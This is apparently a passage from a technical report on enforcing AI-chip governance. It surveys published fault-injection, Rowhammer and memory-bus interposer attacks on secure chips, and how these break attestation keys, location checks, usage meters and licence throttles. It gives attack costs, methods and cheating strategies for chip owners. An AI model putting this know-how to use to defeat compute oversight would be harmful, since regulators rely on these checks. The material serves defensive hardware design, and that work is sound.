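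Bittner and colleagues tested whether the Tegra X2, Nvidia's next chip in the series, which Tesla and Mercedes had used in cars, had the same weakness. They found that its start-up code contained a program loader for factory testing that accepted unsigned software. Nvidia had disabled the loader in the chips it sold by using fuses, which are bits that a manufacturer sets permanently. A voltage glitch made the chip take the wrong branch when it checked the fuses. The researchers could then run their own code with the highest privileges, and they extracted the protected start-up code and the keys for later start-up stages.

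The first success took about eight hours of automated attempts. Once the researchers knew when to disturb the chip, they could repeat the attack in less than ten seconds, and usually in less than two. The attack required physical access and a modified circuit board. The researchers describe the equipment as cheap and readily available but don't give a total cost. Nvidia reproduced the attack and told them that all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. Nvidia could not easily repair the older chips, because a chip's first start-up code is almost entirely fixed at manufacture.

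Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, attacked a chip much closer to the machines in a data centre. AMD's Epyc server processors contain a small security processor that acts as their root of trust and manages a TEE that encrypts customers' virtual machines so that the cloud company's staff cannot read them. When the security processor starts, it loads a public key from a separate memory chip and compares the key with a stored fingerprint. The researchers used voltage glitches to make it accept their own key, after which it ran firmware they had signed.

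They used this firmware to extract the keys with which the processors sign attestations. As proof, they published their paper's title with signatures that anyone could verify using AMD's public keys. The fault broke a check that needed no secret, but this let the attacker's own software read the chip's secrets. Protecting a governed chip's device key against side channels is therefore not enough if the owner can get the security module to run altered firmware.

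The attack worked on all three generations of Epyc then on sale that supported the encryption. It required physical access, connections to the server's circuit board, and tools costing about $42. In the final tests, only between 0.13% and 0.20% of attempts succeeded, but the equipment made about 1,100 attempts an hour without supervision, so a success took less than an hour on average.

AMD had already tried to limit the damage from stolen keys. On the newest processors, the attestation key depended on the firmware's version number, so an update would make an earlier key useless. The attack exposed the secret from which the chip derives these keys, so the researchers could calculate the key for every version. They suggest deriving the key from a fingerprint of the firmware instead. An attacker who ran altered firmware would then get only a key tied to that firmware, but even a harmless update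 would change the key.

### A chip designed to resist faults

The processors in these attacks had little protection against faults. Raspberry Pi's RP2350, a microcontroller launched in August 2024, had glitch detectors and a separate circuit that hardens its start-up code with repeated and encoded checks, so it was a better test of the available defences. Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory, which can permanently store keys and security settings. Nobody had succeeded after a month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

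Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced the results in January 2025. There were four valid entries, and a security company called Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack. All of them required physical access:

- Aedan Cullen interrupted the power to the one-time-programmable memory during start-up. The chip read the wrong security settings and reopened its debugging port, through which he could read the secret.
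- Marius Muench used a voltage glitch to skip one instruction in the code that restarts the chip, which then ran unsigned software.
- Kévin Courdesses used a laser to make the chip check the signature of one program and run another.
- Hextree used two electromagnetic pulses to stop the chip from locking part of its memory.
- IOActive, another security company, read the memory by imaging it with a focused ion beam. This invasive attack could not yet separate the two bits in each neighbouring pair.

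Muench's attack shows how a defence can leave a gap. Raspberry Pi had added fault protection to the code that received the restart command, but that code passed the command to another function, which treated its input as safe. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) later described all five attacks and proposed ways to prevent them.

The company said it had overestimated how well its glitch detectors worked, how hard it was to cause several faults in one attack, and how much it cost to use a laser. A revised chip, the A4, has stronger start-up code and fixes the weakness in how the memory handled a loss of power.

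Plin (2026), in *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, defeated the revised RP2350 by attacking it after start-up. The chip stores the setting that disables debugging in eight copies and obeys it if at least three are set, so a fault would have to clear six of them. But a register can override this setting while the chip is running. Plin located the register's circuits by the faint light that transistors emit when they switch, then used a laser to set two of the register's bits. This re-enabled debugging even though the glitch detectors were at their highest sensitivity. The register's lock did not prevent the attack because it only stopped software from changing the bits.

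Plin then recovered a 128-bit test secret. The chip's firmware normally hides the secret during start-up, but a special reset stopped the chip before the firmware hid it. The attack required exposed silicon and equipment worth about $250,000, and Plin tested only one chip. The cost would deter a hobbyist but hardly a government or a company with thousands of AI accelerators.

### Faults caused by software

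Some faults require no equipment. Computer memory stores bits as small electric charges in rows of cells. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads the same rows until charge leaks from nearby cells and their bits flip, as MITRE's *Hardware Fault Injection* explains. Researchers had known about the problem in ordinary computer memory for about a decade before *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated it on a graphics processor (GPU), Nvidia's A6000, which is common in workstations and available from cloud companies. The bit flips made AI models less accurate. Later attacks used flips in GPU memory to take control of the whole computer.

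Nvidia recommends error-correcting memory as the main defence. This memory stores extra bits with each block of data so it can repair a small number of bit flips. *GPUThor* (2026) produced up to 23,500 times more flips than earlier attacks on GPUs and concluded that error correction was not a secure defence.

These attacks changed data in the GPU's main memory, not in the internal registers of a root of trust. A governed chip would be vulnerable if it kept a usage count or the result of a licence check in that memory. An owner could also repeat such an attack easily by copying a program to thousands of chips, whereas a voltage glitch requires work on every circuit board.

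Software can also sometimes cause a voltage glitch. Buhren and Krachenfels describe attacks in which programs used Intel processors' own voltage controls to disturb SGX, Intel's TEE, and extract keys. Updates blocked software from using those controls. Other researchers then attached wires to the link between the processor and its voltage regulator and sent similar commands directly. Such updates protect the owner from malicious programs but don't stop an owner who can reach the wires.

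| Attack | Target | Access | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bittner and colleagues | Nvidia Tegra X2 | Physical; modified circuit board | "Cheap" equipment, no total | Ran unsigned code; extracted start-up code and keys |
| Buhren and Krachenfels | Security processor in AMD Epyc server chips | Physical; connections to the circuit board | About $42 | Ran their own firmware; extracted attestation keys |
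| Cullen | RP2350 | Physical; control of one power input | None given | Reopened debugging; read the secret |
| Muench | RP2350 | Physical; control of the supply voltage | None given | Ran unsigned code |
| Courdesses | RP2350 | Physical; exposed silicon | Limited budget, no total | Ran unsigned firmware |
| Hextree | RP2350 | Physical; coil above the chip | None given | Read and wrote protected memory |
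| IOActive | RP2350 | Physical; invasive imaging | None given | Read stored bits in combined pairs |
| Plin | RP2350, revised A4 version | Physical; exposed silicon | About $250,000 | Reopened debugging; read a test secret |
| *GPUHammer* | Memory of the Nvidia A6000 | Program on the GPU | No equipment | Flipped bits; made AI models less accurate |
| *GPUThor* | GPU memory with error correction | Program on the GPU | No equipment | Flipped bits despite error correction |

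### The evidence on AI accelerators

None of these experiments physically disturbed the root of trust in a data-centre AI accelerator. Hommes and colleagues list seventeen earlier fault attacks on devices running neural networks, and most of the targets were microcontrollers or reprogrammable chips. The target most like a dedicated AI accelerator was a small Intel USB device, on which 21% of electromagnetic pulses produced wrong answers. The survey covers only embedded devices, so it doesn't show whether data-centre chips would resist such attacks.

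*FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that modern AI hardware is susceptible to physical disturbance. The researchers caused faults in Nvidia's Jetson modules, which combine a processor and a GPU for use in robots.

A data-centre accelerator is larger than a Jetson and uses far more power, which might make it harder to disturb at exactly the right moment, but the AMD attack suggests that size alone is not much protection. An Epyc processor is also a large server chip, but its security processor runs on a separate supply from the main cores, and the attackers could disturb that supply through its regulator. Bittner and colleagues think that large chips can be harder to protect because they have several power supplies to monitor. Nvidia, however, has known about these attacks for years and has patented a glitch detector. Its data-centre chips may be better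 protected than the Tegra X2 was, but public tests would have to show by how much.

### Detectors and limits on retries

A glitch detector monitors a chip's supply voltage and stops the chip if the voltage changes suspiciously. In Nvidia's patented design, circuits on one power supply monitor the other supplies, so a glitch is less likely to disable the detector along with its target. Detectors can still miss glitches with an unusual shape. Hextree found that the RP2350's detectors, at their highest setting, caught many voltage glitches but missed enough to leave attacks feasible. Hextree's electromagnetic pulses were too localized to trigger the detectors.

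A chip's response to a detected glitch matters as much as the share of glitches it detects. At its lowest success rate, the AMD attack succeeded about once every 42 minutes. Suppose the processor had a detector that caught 99% of glitches, including 99% of those that would have worked. If the chip restarted after each detection, the attacker would need 100 times as many attempts, which would take about three days. If the first detection permanently disabled the chip, the attacker would need more than 75,000 chips on average to succeed once.

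Permanent shutdown is dangerous for honest owners, though. An AI accelerator's power use can change sharply when a large calculation starts or stops, and a sensitive detector might mistake the resulting voltage dip for an attack. A less sensitive detector would cause fewer false alarms but miss more glitches.

Designers can also make the program more resistant to faults. It can represent "valid" and "invalid" by two long patterns that differ in many bits, rather than by 1 and 0, so that flipping one bit produces neither. It can count the steps it has completed and stop if one is missing. It can also wait for a random time before a check, so that the attacker doesn't know when to inject a fault. The RP2350 uses random delays, but Hextree found that side-channel measurements could reveal them.

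The simplest form of redundancy is to make the same check twice. If an attacker can bypass each check with a probability of 1%, and the two are independent, both fail together with a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or once in 10,000 attempts. That is little protection if the attacker can keep trying. At the 1,100 attempts an hour of the AMD attack, 10,000 attempts take about nine hours.

A fast attack can succeed sooner than a more reliable one. An attacker who makes 100 attempts a second with a 1% success rate will succeed about once a second, while one who makes three attempts a second with a 10% success rate will wait more than three seconds on average. Slowing the attacker down can therefore help a good deal. If the AMD processor had waited an hour after each failed start, the attack on its newest generation would have taken about a month on average instead of less than an hour.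 To enforce that wait, the chip would need a timer that the owner could not speed up or reset by switching off the power.

A strict limit on attempts is stronger. If the chip locks itself after ten failures, the probability that both checks fail together at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%. The owner of a large fleet can still try ten times on each chip. With 1,000 chips, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. That may not matter much if the attacker gains control of only one chip, but it is a serious problem if that chip contains a secret that works on all the others.

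The limit also depends on how the chip counts. The chip has to record each attempt before it runs the check. Otherwise, the owner could cut the power after a failure but before the chip records it. The count must survive a loss of power, and it must also resist faults. It cannot reset to zero after each success, because an owner attacking the check on start-up software could fail nine times, start the chip with genuine software to clear the count, and then try nine more times.

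### When one disturbance defeats both checks

The figure of one in 10,000 assumes that bypassing the first check makes it no easier to bypass the second. In general, the probability of bypassing both is the probability of bypassing the first multiplied by the probability of bypassing the second *given that the first has been bypassed*. If one disturbance often affects both checks, that conditional probability could be 50% instead of 1%. An attacker would then bypass both about once in 200 attempts, and would have almost a 5% chance of succeeding within a limit of ten attempts.

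Cullen's attack on the RP2350 exploited a dependence of this kind. Because a loss of power could corrupt the security settings as the chip read them from memory, the designers made it read a known "guard" value close to each important setting. A wrong guard value would indicate that the setting was unreliable too. But when the memory lost power, it could keep returning the last value it had read successfully. Cullen cut the power just after the chip had read a guard value, so the chip went on receiving that value in place of the real settings. The guard checks still passed, and the guard value, read as a setting, happened to allow debugging.

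Two checks can also fail together because they use the same wrong data. Courdesses's laser pulse made the RP2350 calculate the fingerprint of a genuine signed program instead of the program it was about to run. If the chip had repeated only the final comparison, it would have accepted the same fingerprint again. To catch the fault, it would have had to read the program again and recalculate the fingerprint.

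Designers can make the checks more independent by putting them on separate circuits with separate power supplies, running them at unpredictable times and having each one collect its own data. A voltage glitch is then less likely to affect both checks, and a laser would have to hit two places. But the chip also has to act on the results separately. If two licence checks write their results to one bit that releases the throttle, an attacker with a laser can change that bit directly, much as Plin bypassed the eight stored copies of the RP2350's debugging setting.

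## What an attestation proves after a physical attack

After Buhren and Krachenfels extracted attestation keys from AMD's processors, they could sign anything they liked, and the signature would pass verification with AMD's public key. Verification correctly showed which key had made the signature, and the key was real. But a valid signature alone doesn't tell a regulator what they want to know about the chip.

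### From the manufacturer to the signed reply

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how attestation works on the H100, a widely used AI accelerator. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private identity key, called the device key, into each chip's fuses. Nvidia keeps the matching public key and destroys its own copies of the private one. A certificate, which is a signed statement about who owns a public key, lets anyone confirm that the key belongs to a chip Nvidia made.

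The identity key doesn't sign reports itself. At each full reset the chip generates a separate attestation key, and the identity key signs a certificate for it. A verifier can therefore follow the certificates from Nvidia to the identity key, and from there to the attestation key. A check goes as follows:

1. The verifier's software sends the GPU a fresh random challenge of at least 128 bits.
2. The GPU puts the challenge into a report, along with measurements of its hardware and software, and signs the report with the attestation key.
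3. The verifier follows the certificates back to Nvidia and confirms that Nvidia has not revoked any of them.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the challenge.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values for that GPU model and driver version.

The challenge, also called a nonce, stops an owner from recording a good report and sending it again later. Unlike the nonce k in ECDSA, it doesn't have to be secret. Nvidia's verification service also stores each challenge for 24 hours and rejects a second request that uses it for the same chip.

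When all five steps succeed, it is tempting to conclude that the chip did the work in question under the stated conditions. That conclusion combines four claims:

- A particular key signed the report.
- Only the genuine chip holds that key.
- The measurement in the report was true.
- The chip that made the measurement did the work.

The signature proves only that a particular key signed the report. The chip is the key's sole holder only if its circuits haven't leaked it. Whether the measurement is true depends on the circuits and firmware that took it. Nertney writes that the H100's start-up checks ensure that it always runs authentic firmware, but fault attacks have defeated such checks on other chips. A faulty usage meter would also give the chip a false number to sign. Even a true report from a genuine chip may not concern the job the verifier wants to check.

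### Why encrypted memory can leak

In 2025, researchers stole attestation keys from server processors by recording traffic on the memory bus, the wires between a processor and its memory modules. Such attacks generally demand less of the attacker than fault injection, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). The TEEs in these processors encrypt the data they send to memory, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted block.

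Suppose a program keeps a yes-or-no answer at one address, and an eavesdropper sees the encrypted blocks 7C, 7C, 19 and 7C. The first, second and fourth answers must be the same. If the eavesdropper knows that the first was "yes", they can work out the rest without the encryption key. The method works whenever a location can hold only a few values, because the eavesdropper can build a dictionary that matches each encrypted block to its meaning.

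To save time, many programs that sign with ECDSA process the nonce a few bits at a time and look up each group in a small table. With groups of four bits, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit nonce takes 64 lookups. An eavesdropper who recognises the entries can reconstruct the nonce and calculate the private key from a single signature. Constant-time code does not prevent this, because the leak comes from the values themselves.

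The usual remedy is to mix a new number into the encryption every time, as Nvidia does on the link between processor and GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, call repeated encrypted data on that link "unacceptable" because it could reveal information to an attacker. Both ends of the link count messages, so an old message fails to decrypt if it is sent again, and each message carries a tag that exposes any alteration.

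Memory is harder to protect because the processor may read a block long after writing it, and would need to keep the extra number for every block until then. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes the deterministic scheme as a step back from Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers, which covered only 512 megabytes. Intel changed the scheme to protect up to a terabyte in servers, and the change also removed the checks for altered or outdated data.

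### Three attacks on the memory bus

All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the memory traffic, while Battering RAM interferes with it.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, an attack on SGX in Intel's third-generation Xeon server processors, which use the older DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attack required physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics. The researchers extracted SGX's attestation key, which lets anyone who holds it sign reports about programs that never ran inside SGX.

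Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a custom interposer that cost less than 50 euros. The interposer makes two memory addresses lead to the same stored data, which let the researchers read and change memory that SGX was supposed to protect. This access threatens the accuracy of measurements as well as the secrecy of keys. A processor measures a program when it loads it, so an attacker who can write to protected memory could alter the program afterwards, and the earlier report would still be valid but no longer describe the running program.

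TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for such an attack would cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 and think a hobbyist could do the same. They also needed control of the server's operating system, which an owner already has. Their main target was TDX, Intel's TEE for whole virtual machines. SGX and TDX both rely on the same Intel-signed program, which holds a long-lived certification key for the machine. The researchers extracted this key from a fifth-generation Xeon that Intel's system rated as fully up to date.

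Like the H100's identity key, the stolen key certifies the keys that sign reports. Chuang and colleagues used it to certify attestation keys they had created, and could then forge any SGX or TDX report on a computer with no protection.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers recovered ECDSA keys from standard encryption software in a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that prevents the host's software from reading the encrypted memory, but it does not stop someone connected to the wires. The keys belonged to the customer and were not the ones AMD processors use to sign attestations, so the attack broke the virtual machine's secrecy but did not let the researchers forge AMD's signature.

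A physical attack can expose data even if the attestation keys stay protected. Secret, a blockchain network, gave all its validating machines the same master key, which they kept inside SGX. Chuang and colleagues read one machine's private key directly from its protected memory and used it to obtain the master key, without forging an attestation.

| Attack | Target | Access | Reported cost | Result |
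|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | SGX on third-generation Intel Xeon, DDR4 | Physical; interposer that listens | Under $1,000 | Extracted the attestation key, which can sign false SGX reports |
| Battering RAM | SGX on third-generation Intel Xeon, DDR4 | Physical; interposer that redirects memory accesses | Under 50 euros | Read and changed protected memory |
| TEE.fail on Intel | SGX and TDX on fifth-generation Xeon, DDR5 | Physical; interposer that listens, and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Extracted the machine's certification key; forged SGX and TDX reports |
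| TEE.fail on AMD | Protected virtual machines on Zen 5 Epyc, DDR5 | Physical; interposer that listens | Under $1,000 | Extracted customers' signing keys |

### A genuine report from the wrong GPU

Chuang and colleagues also defeated a check on Nvidia GPUs without extracting a key from a GPU. In its protected mode, an H100 works with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The GPU's driver runs inside that virtual machine and sets up an encrypted session with the GPU. To check this setup, a remote customer needs a report from the processor about the virtual machine and another from the GPU. Intel says its verification service collects the two sets of evidence independently and forwards the GPU's part to Nvidia.

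Nothing in the GPU's report tied it to the virtual machine presenting it. Ordinarily, the customer can rely on the software in the virtual machine to request a report from the GPU it is actually using. But an attacker who can forge the processor's report can replace that software with an unprotected program, which can pass the customer's challenge to a genuine GPU in another computer and return the answer. Chuang and colleagues used this method to pass Nvidia's attestation while running two applications, one of them an interface to a language model, outside any TEE.

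The fresh challenge could not prevent this, because the borrowed GPU answered it live. That GPU signed the report with a key only it held, and the measurement was true, but the claim that it did the work was false.

For compute governance, the damage depends on what the regulator wants to verify. If every registered accelerator signs its own usage count, a report borrowed from a second GPU doesn't hide the first GPU's work, because the first GPU is still counting its own usage. The regulator only has to require a report from every chip. But if a developer must show that a certain safety evaluation ran on certain hardware, a borrowed report could be enough to fake the evidence.

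This kind of interposer would also be hard to use on an H100's own memory, which sits inside the same package as the processor and has no socket. An attacker would have to open the package, which none of the three attacks did. This is some reassurance that interposers don't threaten the GPU's device key, but it doesn't apply to the power analysis and fault attacks described earlier.

### What the manufacturers promise

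Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that such attacks fall outside the protection it offers. It cited its own 2021 paper, which had said the same, and declined to give the attacks an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel said its memory encryption provides "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". Its announcement *TEE.fail* (28 October 2025) maintained this position for newer processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published the same day, says that AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for its TEE.

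Intel offers an optional mode that checks the integrity of memory on fifth-generation Xeons and some Xeon 6 processors, and recommends it as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel does not claim that the mode stops eavesdropping, and an integrity check would not be expected to, because eavesdropping does not alter data. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not update the memory encryption in existing processors, so they expect bus attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

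Nvidia has promised more protection against physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur, whose paper appeared two months before TEE.fail, put "basic physical attacks" in scope and "sophisticated" ones out of scope. One of their stated goals is to prevent interposers on the memory bus, or on the link between processor and GPU, from leaking data or code. But they leave the protection of the virtual machine's memory to the processor's manufacturer, and Intel and AMD both disclaim protection against memory-bus interposers, so Nvidia cannot keep the promise alone. Nvidia has closed one gap in its own hardware by letting its newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt the fast links between GPUs, which Hopper's eight-GPU protected mode leaves unencrypted.

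The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and worries about other customers or a dishonest administrator. The building has guards, and the cloud company would lose a lot of business if anyone caught it tampering with the bank's server. The position is much less reasonable for a blockchain network that lets strangers join with their own machines, and useless for a regulator whose main suspect is the owner of the building. Nvidia's current documentation still describes deployments for AI labs in which the customer should not have to trust the infrastructure's owner.

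### Copied keys and location checks

A location check measures how long a chip takes to return a signed attestation. If the reply arrives over fibre within 10 milliseconds of the challenge, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server that sent the challenge, or 100 kilometres for each millisecond of round-trip time. Radio links carry signals at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a regulator who allows for them should assume a distance of up to 1,500 kilometres.

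The bound applies to whichever device holds the key. Suppose an owner has smuggled a chip to a place 4,000 kilometres from the server. An honest reply over fibre would take at least 40 milliseconds. The owner could put a computer 500 kilometres from the server to receive the challenges. If the key is still inside the chip, that computer has to forward each challenge and wait for the answer, which takes just as long. If the owner has copied the key, the nearby computer can sign the reply within about 5 milliseconds, and the regulator would conclude that the chip was within 500 kilometres of the server.

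Location checks therefore resist the trick that worked on Nvidia's GPU reports, at least over long distances. Forwarding a challenge across a continent takes tens of milliseconds, but forwarding it to another computer in the same building takes only a few microseconds, which nobody would notice in an internet measurement.

A copied key also limits how much signing time the regulator can subtract when calculating the distance bound. The regulator can safely subtract only the time that the fastest possible signer would need. If the chip needs 2 milliseconds to sign, subtracting them would reduce the bound from 1,000 kilometres to 800. But an ordinary computer with the copied key might sign in a tenth of that time, so it could be more than 800 kilometres away and still reply as quickly as the chip would from 800.

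Adding more servers to the location check doesn't help, because they all measure the distance to the computer with the key. The regulator could look for responses signed with the same key from two places, but the owner can prevent them by blocking challenges to the real chip. Stealing the CPU key, as in TEE.fail, would defeat a location check that runs in the server's processor, but not one that an accelerator signs with its own device key.

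### Better memory and linked reports

Some of these weaknesses have engineering solutions. Memory encryption can stop eavesdropping if it never produces the same encrypted block twice. To stop tampering, the processor can store a tag with each block, calculated from the data and a secret key. An attacker could still put back an old block with its old tag, so the processor must also check that each block is the latest version. This property, called freshness, requires counters that the attacker cannot turn back.

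All this takes space and time. If every 64-byte block had an 8-byte tag, a terabyte of memory would need another 125 gigabytes for tags, even without counters. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes to protect the connection instead. The processor and the memory module would identify each other with certificates, then agree on a new secret key and a shared counter whenever the power came on or someone replaced a module. An interposer between them would lack the key. But the memory module would need its own device key, which the owner could attack in the same ways as any other. An eavesdropper could also still see when the processor was reading and when it was writing.

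A governed accelerator could avoid much of the problem by never letting its device key leave the chip's security module. Intel's certification key was vulnerable because the program that used it kept its working data in ordinary memory modules, where anyone with an interposer could reach it. A signing circuit needs very little memory, so a designer can put all of that memory on the chip.

Linking the reports would let a verifier detect the borrowed GPU. The GPU's signed report and the processor's report on the virtual machine could both include the public key that the virtual machine used to open its session with the GPU. If the keys differed, the verifier would know that the reports did not belong together. A draft standard published through the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, is meant to provide a combined check of this kind for Intel virtual machines with Nvidia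 GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It would let a customer confirm that the processor, virtual machine and GPUs are cryptographically bound before releasing secrets to them. No general fix appears to have reached the market by late 2026.

Linking the reports would not protect against a stolen processor key. The attacker could still forge the virtual machine's report and open a session with a genuine GPU of their own. The keys would match, and the customer's data would go to an unprotected computer. A regulator would do better to rely on reports signed by the accelerator alone, which should include the job's fingerprint where the job matters.

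### Revoking stolen keys

When a manufacturer learns that someone has stolen a key, it can add the key's certificate to a public list, and verifiers will then reject anything the key signs. Nvidia's service checks every certificate in the chain against the list. A verifier without an internet connection has to use a saved copy, which Nertney warns may be out of date.

Detecting the theft is harder. A passive interposer leaves the processor unchanged, and the machine in TEE.fail had the best status Intel's system could give it. An owner who copies a key also has good reason not to report it. The manufacturer may know that a whole generation of processors is vulnerable without knowing which keys have been stolen. It can revoke all of that generation's keys, which would cut off every honest owner, or wait for evidence about particular machines. Manufacturers tend to wait, and in 2022 vulnerable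 SGX machines kept their trusted status for months after researchers had published the flaws, according to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

In some designs an update can replace a key, but only if the attacker has not obtained the secret from which the key is derived. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack on AMD's Epyc Milan processors. The attack uses a flaw in how the security processor decrypts its firmware to run the attacker's code there, then uses a weakness in the access controls on the chip's fuses to extract the seed from which the processor derives its attestation keys. As with the voltage glitch of 2021, an attacker with the seed can also calculate the keys for later firmware versions, so the only remedy is to stop trusting that processor.

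An H100 would be in the same position if someone extracted its identity key, because the key is stored in fuses and Nvidia cannot replace it. Revocation would permanently exclude the chip from attestation. A buyer who used the chip honestly after the key was stolen would lose the ability to attest, while an owner in a country beyond the regulator's reach could keep using it for any work that needs no attestation.

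A regulator could limit the damage from a copied key by using certificates that expire. If a chip's certificate lasted 90 days and renewal required an inspector to see the chip, a thief could use the copied key for at most 90 days after the last visit. Automatic renewal over the internet would not impose this limit, since the thief could request it with the copied key.

### Proof of a trusted site

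Since the attacks became public, some operators have started to check where a machine is before they trust its attestation. Chuang and colleagues describe services that confirm a processor is in a secure cloud, and stricter ones that accept only processors on a list of machines known to be in safe places. Intel similarly suggests that the owner of a site can identify which processors' certificates it holds to show which machines it controls. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes such an assurance for protected virtual machines in data centres.

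A list of approved machines improves protection against outsiders. Someone who buys a server and extracts its key at home gains nothing, because that key isn't on the list. They would have to get an interposer into a listed machine in a guarded building. This protection depends on the list being accurate and on nobody having copied a machine's key before the machine was listed.

Cloud customers can accept a data centre operator's statement about its own building because they trust the operator, but a regulator that suspects the operator can give that statement little weight. A location check cannot settle the matter either, because it depends on the same device key that an attacker may have copied, and a radius of several hundred kilometres does not show whether the chip is in a guarded hall or a laboratory next door. The regulator would need someone independent on site, such as an inspector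 who can match serial numbers to machines and look for hardware that should not be there.

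## Protecting usage counts and licences

An inspector can confirm that a chip is still in its rack but can't see how much it has computed since the last visit, so the regulator relies on the chip's own usage count. A licensing scheme also relies on the chip to slow down or stop when the count reaches its limit. An owner can cheat by making the count too low or by keeping the chip running past the limit, and neither requires the device key.

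### From the clock tick to the throttle

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licensing scheme that a manufacturer could add to existing chips with a firmware update. The example licence permits 10^15 clock cycles, which would last about eleven and a half days on a chip running at 1 gigahertz. The chip adds these cycles to its allowance, subtracts them as it runs, and halts when the allowance reaches zero.

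Between the event that the chip counts and the throttle that stops it, a fault could help the owner at every step:

1. **Event.** A clock tick or a finished operation sends a signal to the meter. If the owner blocks the signal, the chip does the work without counting it.
2. **Meter.** A register holds the allowance. If it has 64 bits, changing the top one from 0 to 1 adds 2^63 cycles, enough for 292 years at 1 gigahertz.
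3. **Working memory.** Firmware copies the number and updates it. A fault can make the firmware skip an update or read an old value.
4. **Permanent storage.** The chip saves the number so that it survives a loss of power. A badly timed power cut can prevent the save or leave it half finished.
5. **Signed report.** The security module signs whatever number reaches it, so a fault on the way there produces a valid signature on a false number.
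6. **Throttle.** The chip compares its usage with the limit. A fault can skip the comparison or change the signal that slows the chip down.

An owner who disables only the throttle leaves the usage count accurate. If the chip also has to send signed reports, the regulator will see that it has done more work than its licences allow. Corrupting the meter is more useful to an attacker who wants to avoid detection, because the throttle and the report then both rely on the same false number.

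Some of these faults are easy to limit. A register that holds at most 10^15 cycles needs only 50 bits, and changing one of them could add no more than six and a half days. Designers can also compare several meters. If one shows an idle chip while another shows heavy memory traffic, at least one reading is wrong. Petrie notes that a failed comparison must carry a penalty, such as the loss of the remaining allowance. Otherwise, the owner can keep trying until the meters agree on a false value.

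### Why a performance counter is not a secure meter

AI accelerators already have performance counters that measure many of the things a regulator would want to know. Programmers use them to find the slow parts of a program, by setting a counter to zero, running some code and reading the result. A regulator can't rely on these counters because users can reset them. An owner could run a chip for a month and reset the counter an hour before the report.

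A secure meter has to reject such commands. O'Gara and colleagues would allow a reset only in defined circumstances, such as the renewal of a licence. They would also protect the path from the meter to the component that reports its value, because altered firmware on that path could change the number. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) instead looks for signs of GPU activity that don't depend on trusted firmware or the manufacturer's counters.

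Designers also have to choose what to count. A meter that counts only floating-point operations, the usual arithmetic for training, would miss matrix multiplication done with integers. Petrie prefers clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they roughly measure time, which is simple to regulate. But an idle chip uses up its licence as fast as a busy one.

If a usage meter has its own clock, the chip's owner could slow the meter without slowing the work. Petrie suggests comparing several of the chip's clocks to detect this. A meter that counts cycles of the clock driving the arithmetic units avoids this problem, because slowing that clock also slows the work.

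### When the power fails

A usage count changes constantly, so the chip keeps it in fast memory that loses its contents without power. Flash memory keeps its contents but is slower to write and wears out. O'Gara and colleagues describe one compromise, which is to save the count to flash at regular intervals, such as once an hour.

If a chip saves its usage count every hour, a power failure just before a save can erase up to an hour of recorded use. An owner can exploit this by cutting the power 59 minutes after each start. If the chip takes five minutes to restart, it works for 59 of every 64 minutes, or 92% of the time, and the saved count never changes.

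The chip can close this gap by adding a full hour to the saved count whenever it starts. It has to save the new total before it does any work, or the owner could cut the power again and undo the addition. The added hour overcounts an honest owner's use by a full hour if the power fails right after a save, and by half an hour on average if it fails at random moments. The overcount is at most one hour in 168, or 0.6%, for a chip that restarts once a week, and one hour in 24, or about 4%, for a chip that restarts once a day.

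Saving more often reduces the overcharge but wears out the memory faster. If one memory location survives 100,000 writes, hourly saves would wear it out in more than eleven years, and saves every minute would do so in 69 days. The chip could spread the writes over many locations, but this would require more memory.

An emergency save can avoid the overcharge. When the supply fails, a capacitor with a little stored charge powers the chip long enough to copy the exact count into flash. An owner may be able to remove the capacitor or disturb the voltage during the copy, so the chip still needs the hourly saves. It could write a mark after each successful emergency save. At the next start, it would add the full hour if the mark was missing, or erase the mark if it was present. Honest owners would then rarely be overcharged, and an owner who sabotaged the capacitor would gain nothing.

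All these methods assume that the owner can't write to the flash directly. If the flash is a separate chip on the circuit board, the owner can copy its contents and write them back later. Signing the contents doesn't prevent this, because the old copy has a valid signature.

A count stored in one-way fuses is much harder to turn back. The chip burns one fuse for each increment, so the count is the number of burnt fuses. But fuses are scarce, which makes them better for counting licences than for counting hours. Petrie guesses that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuses. If a chip had 100, they would last about four days at one per hour, or almost four years at one per two-week licence.

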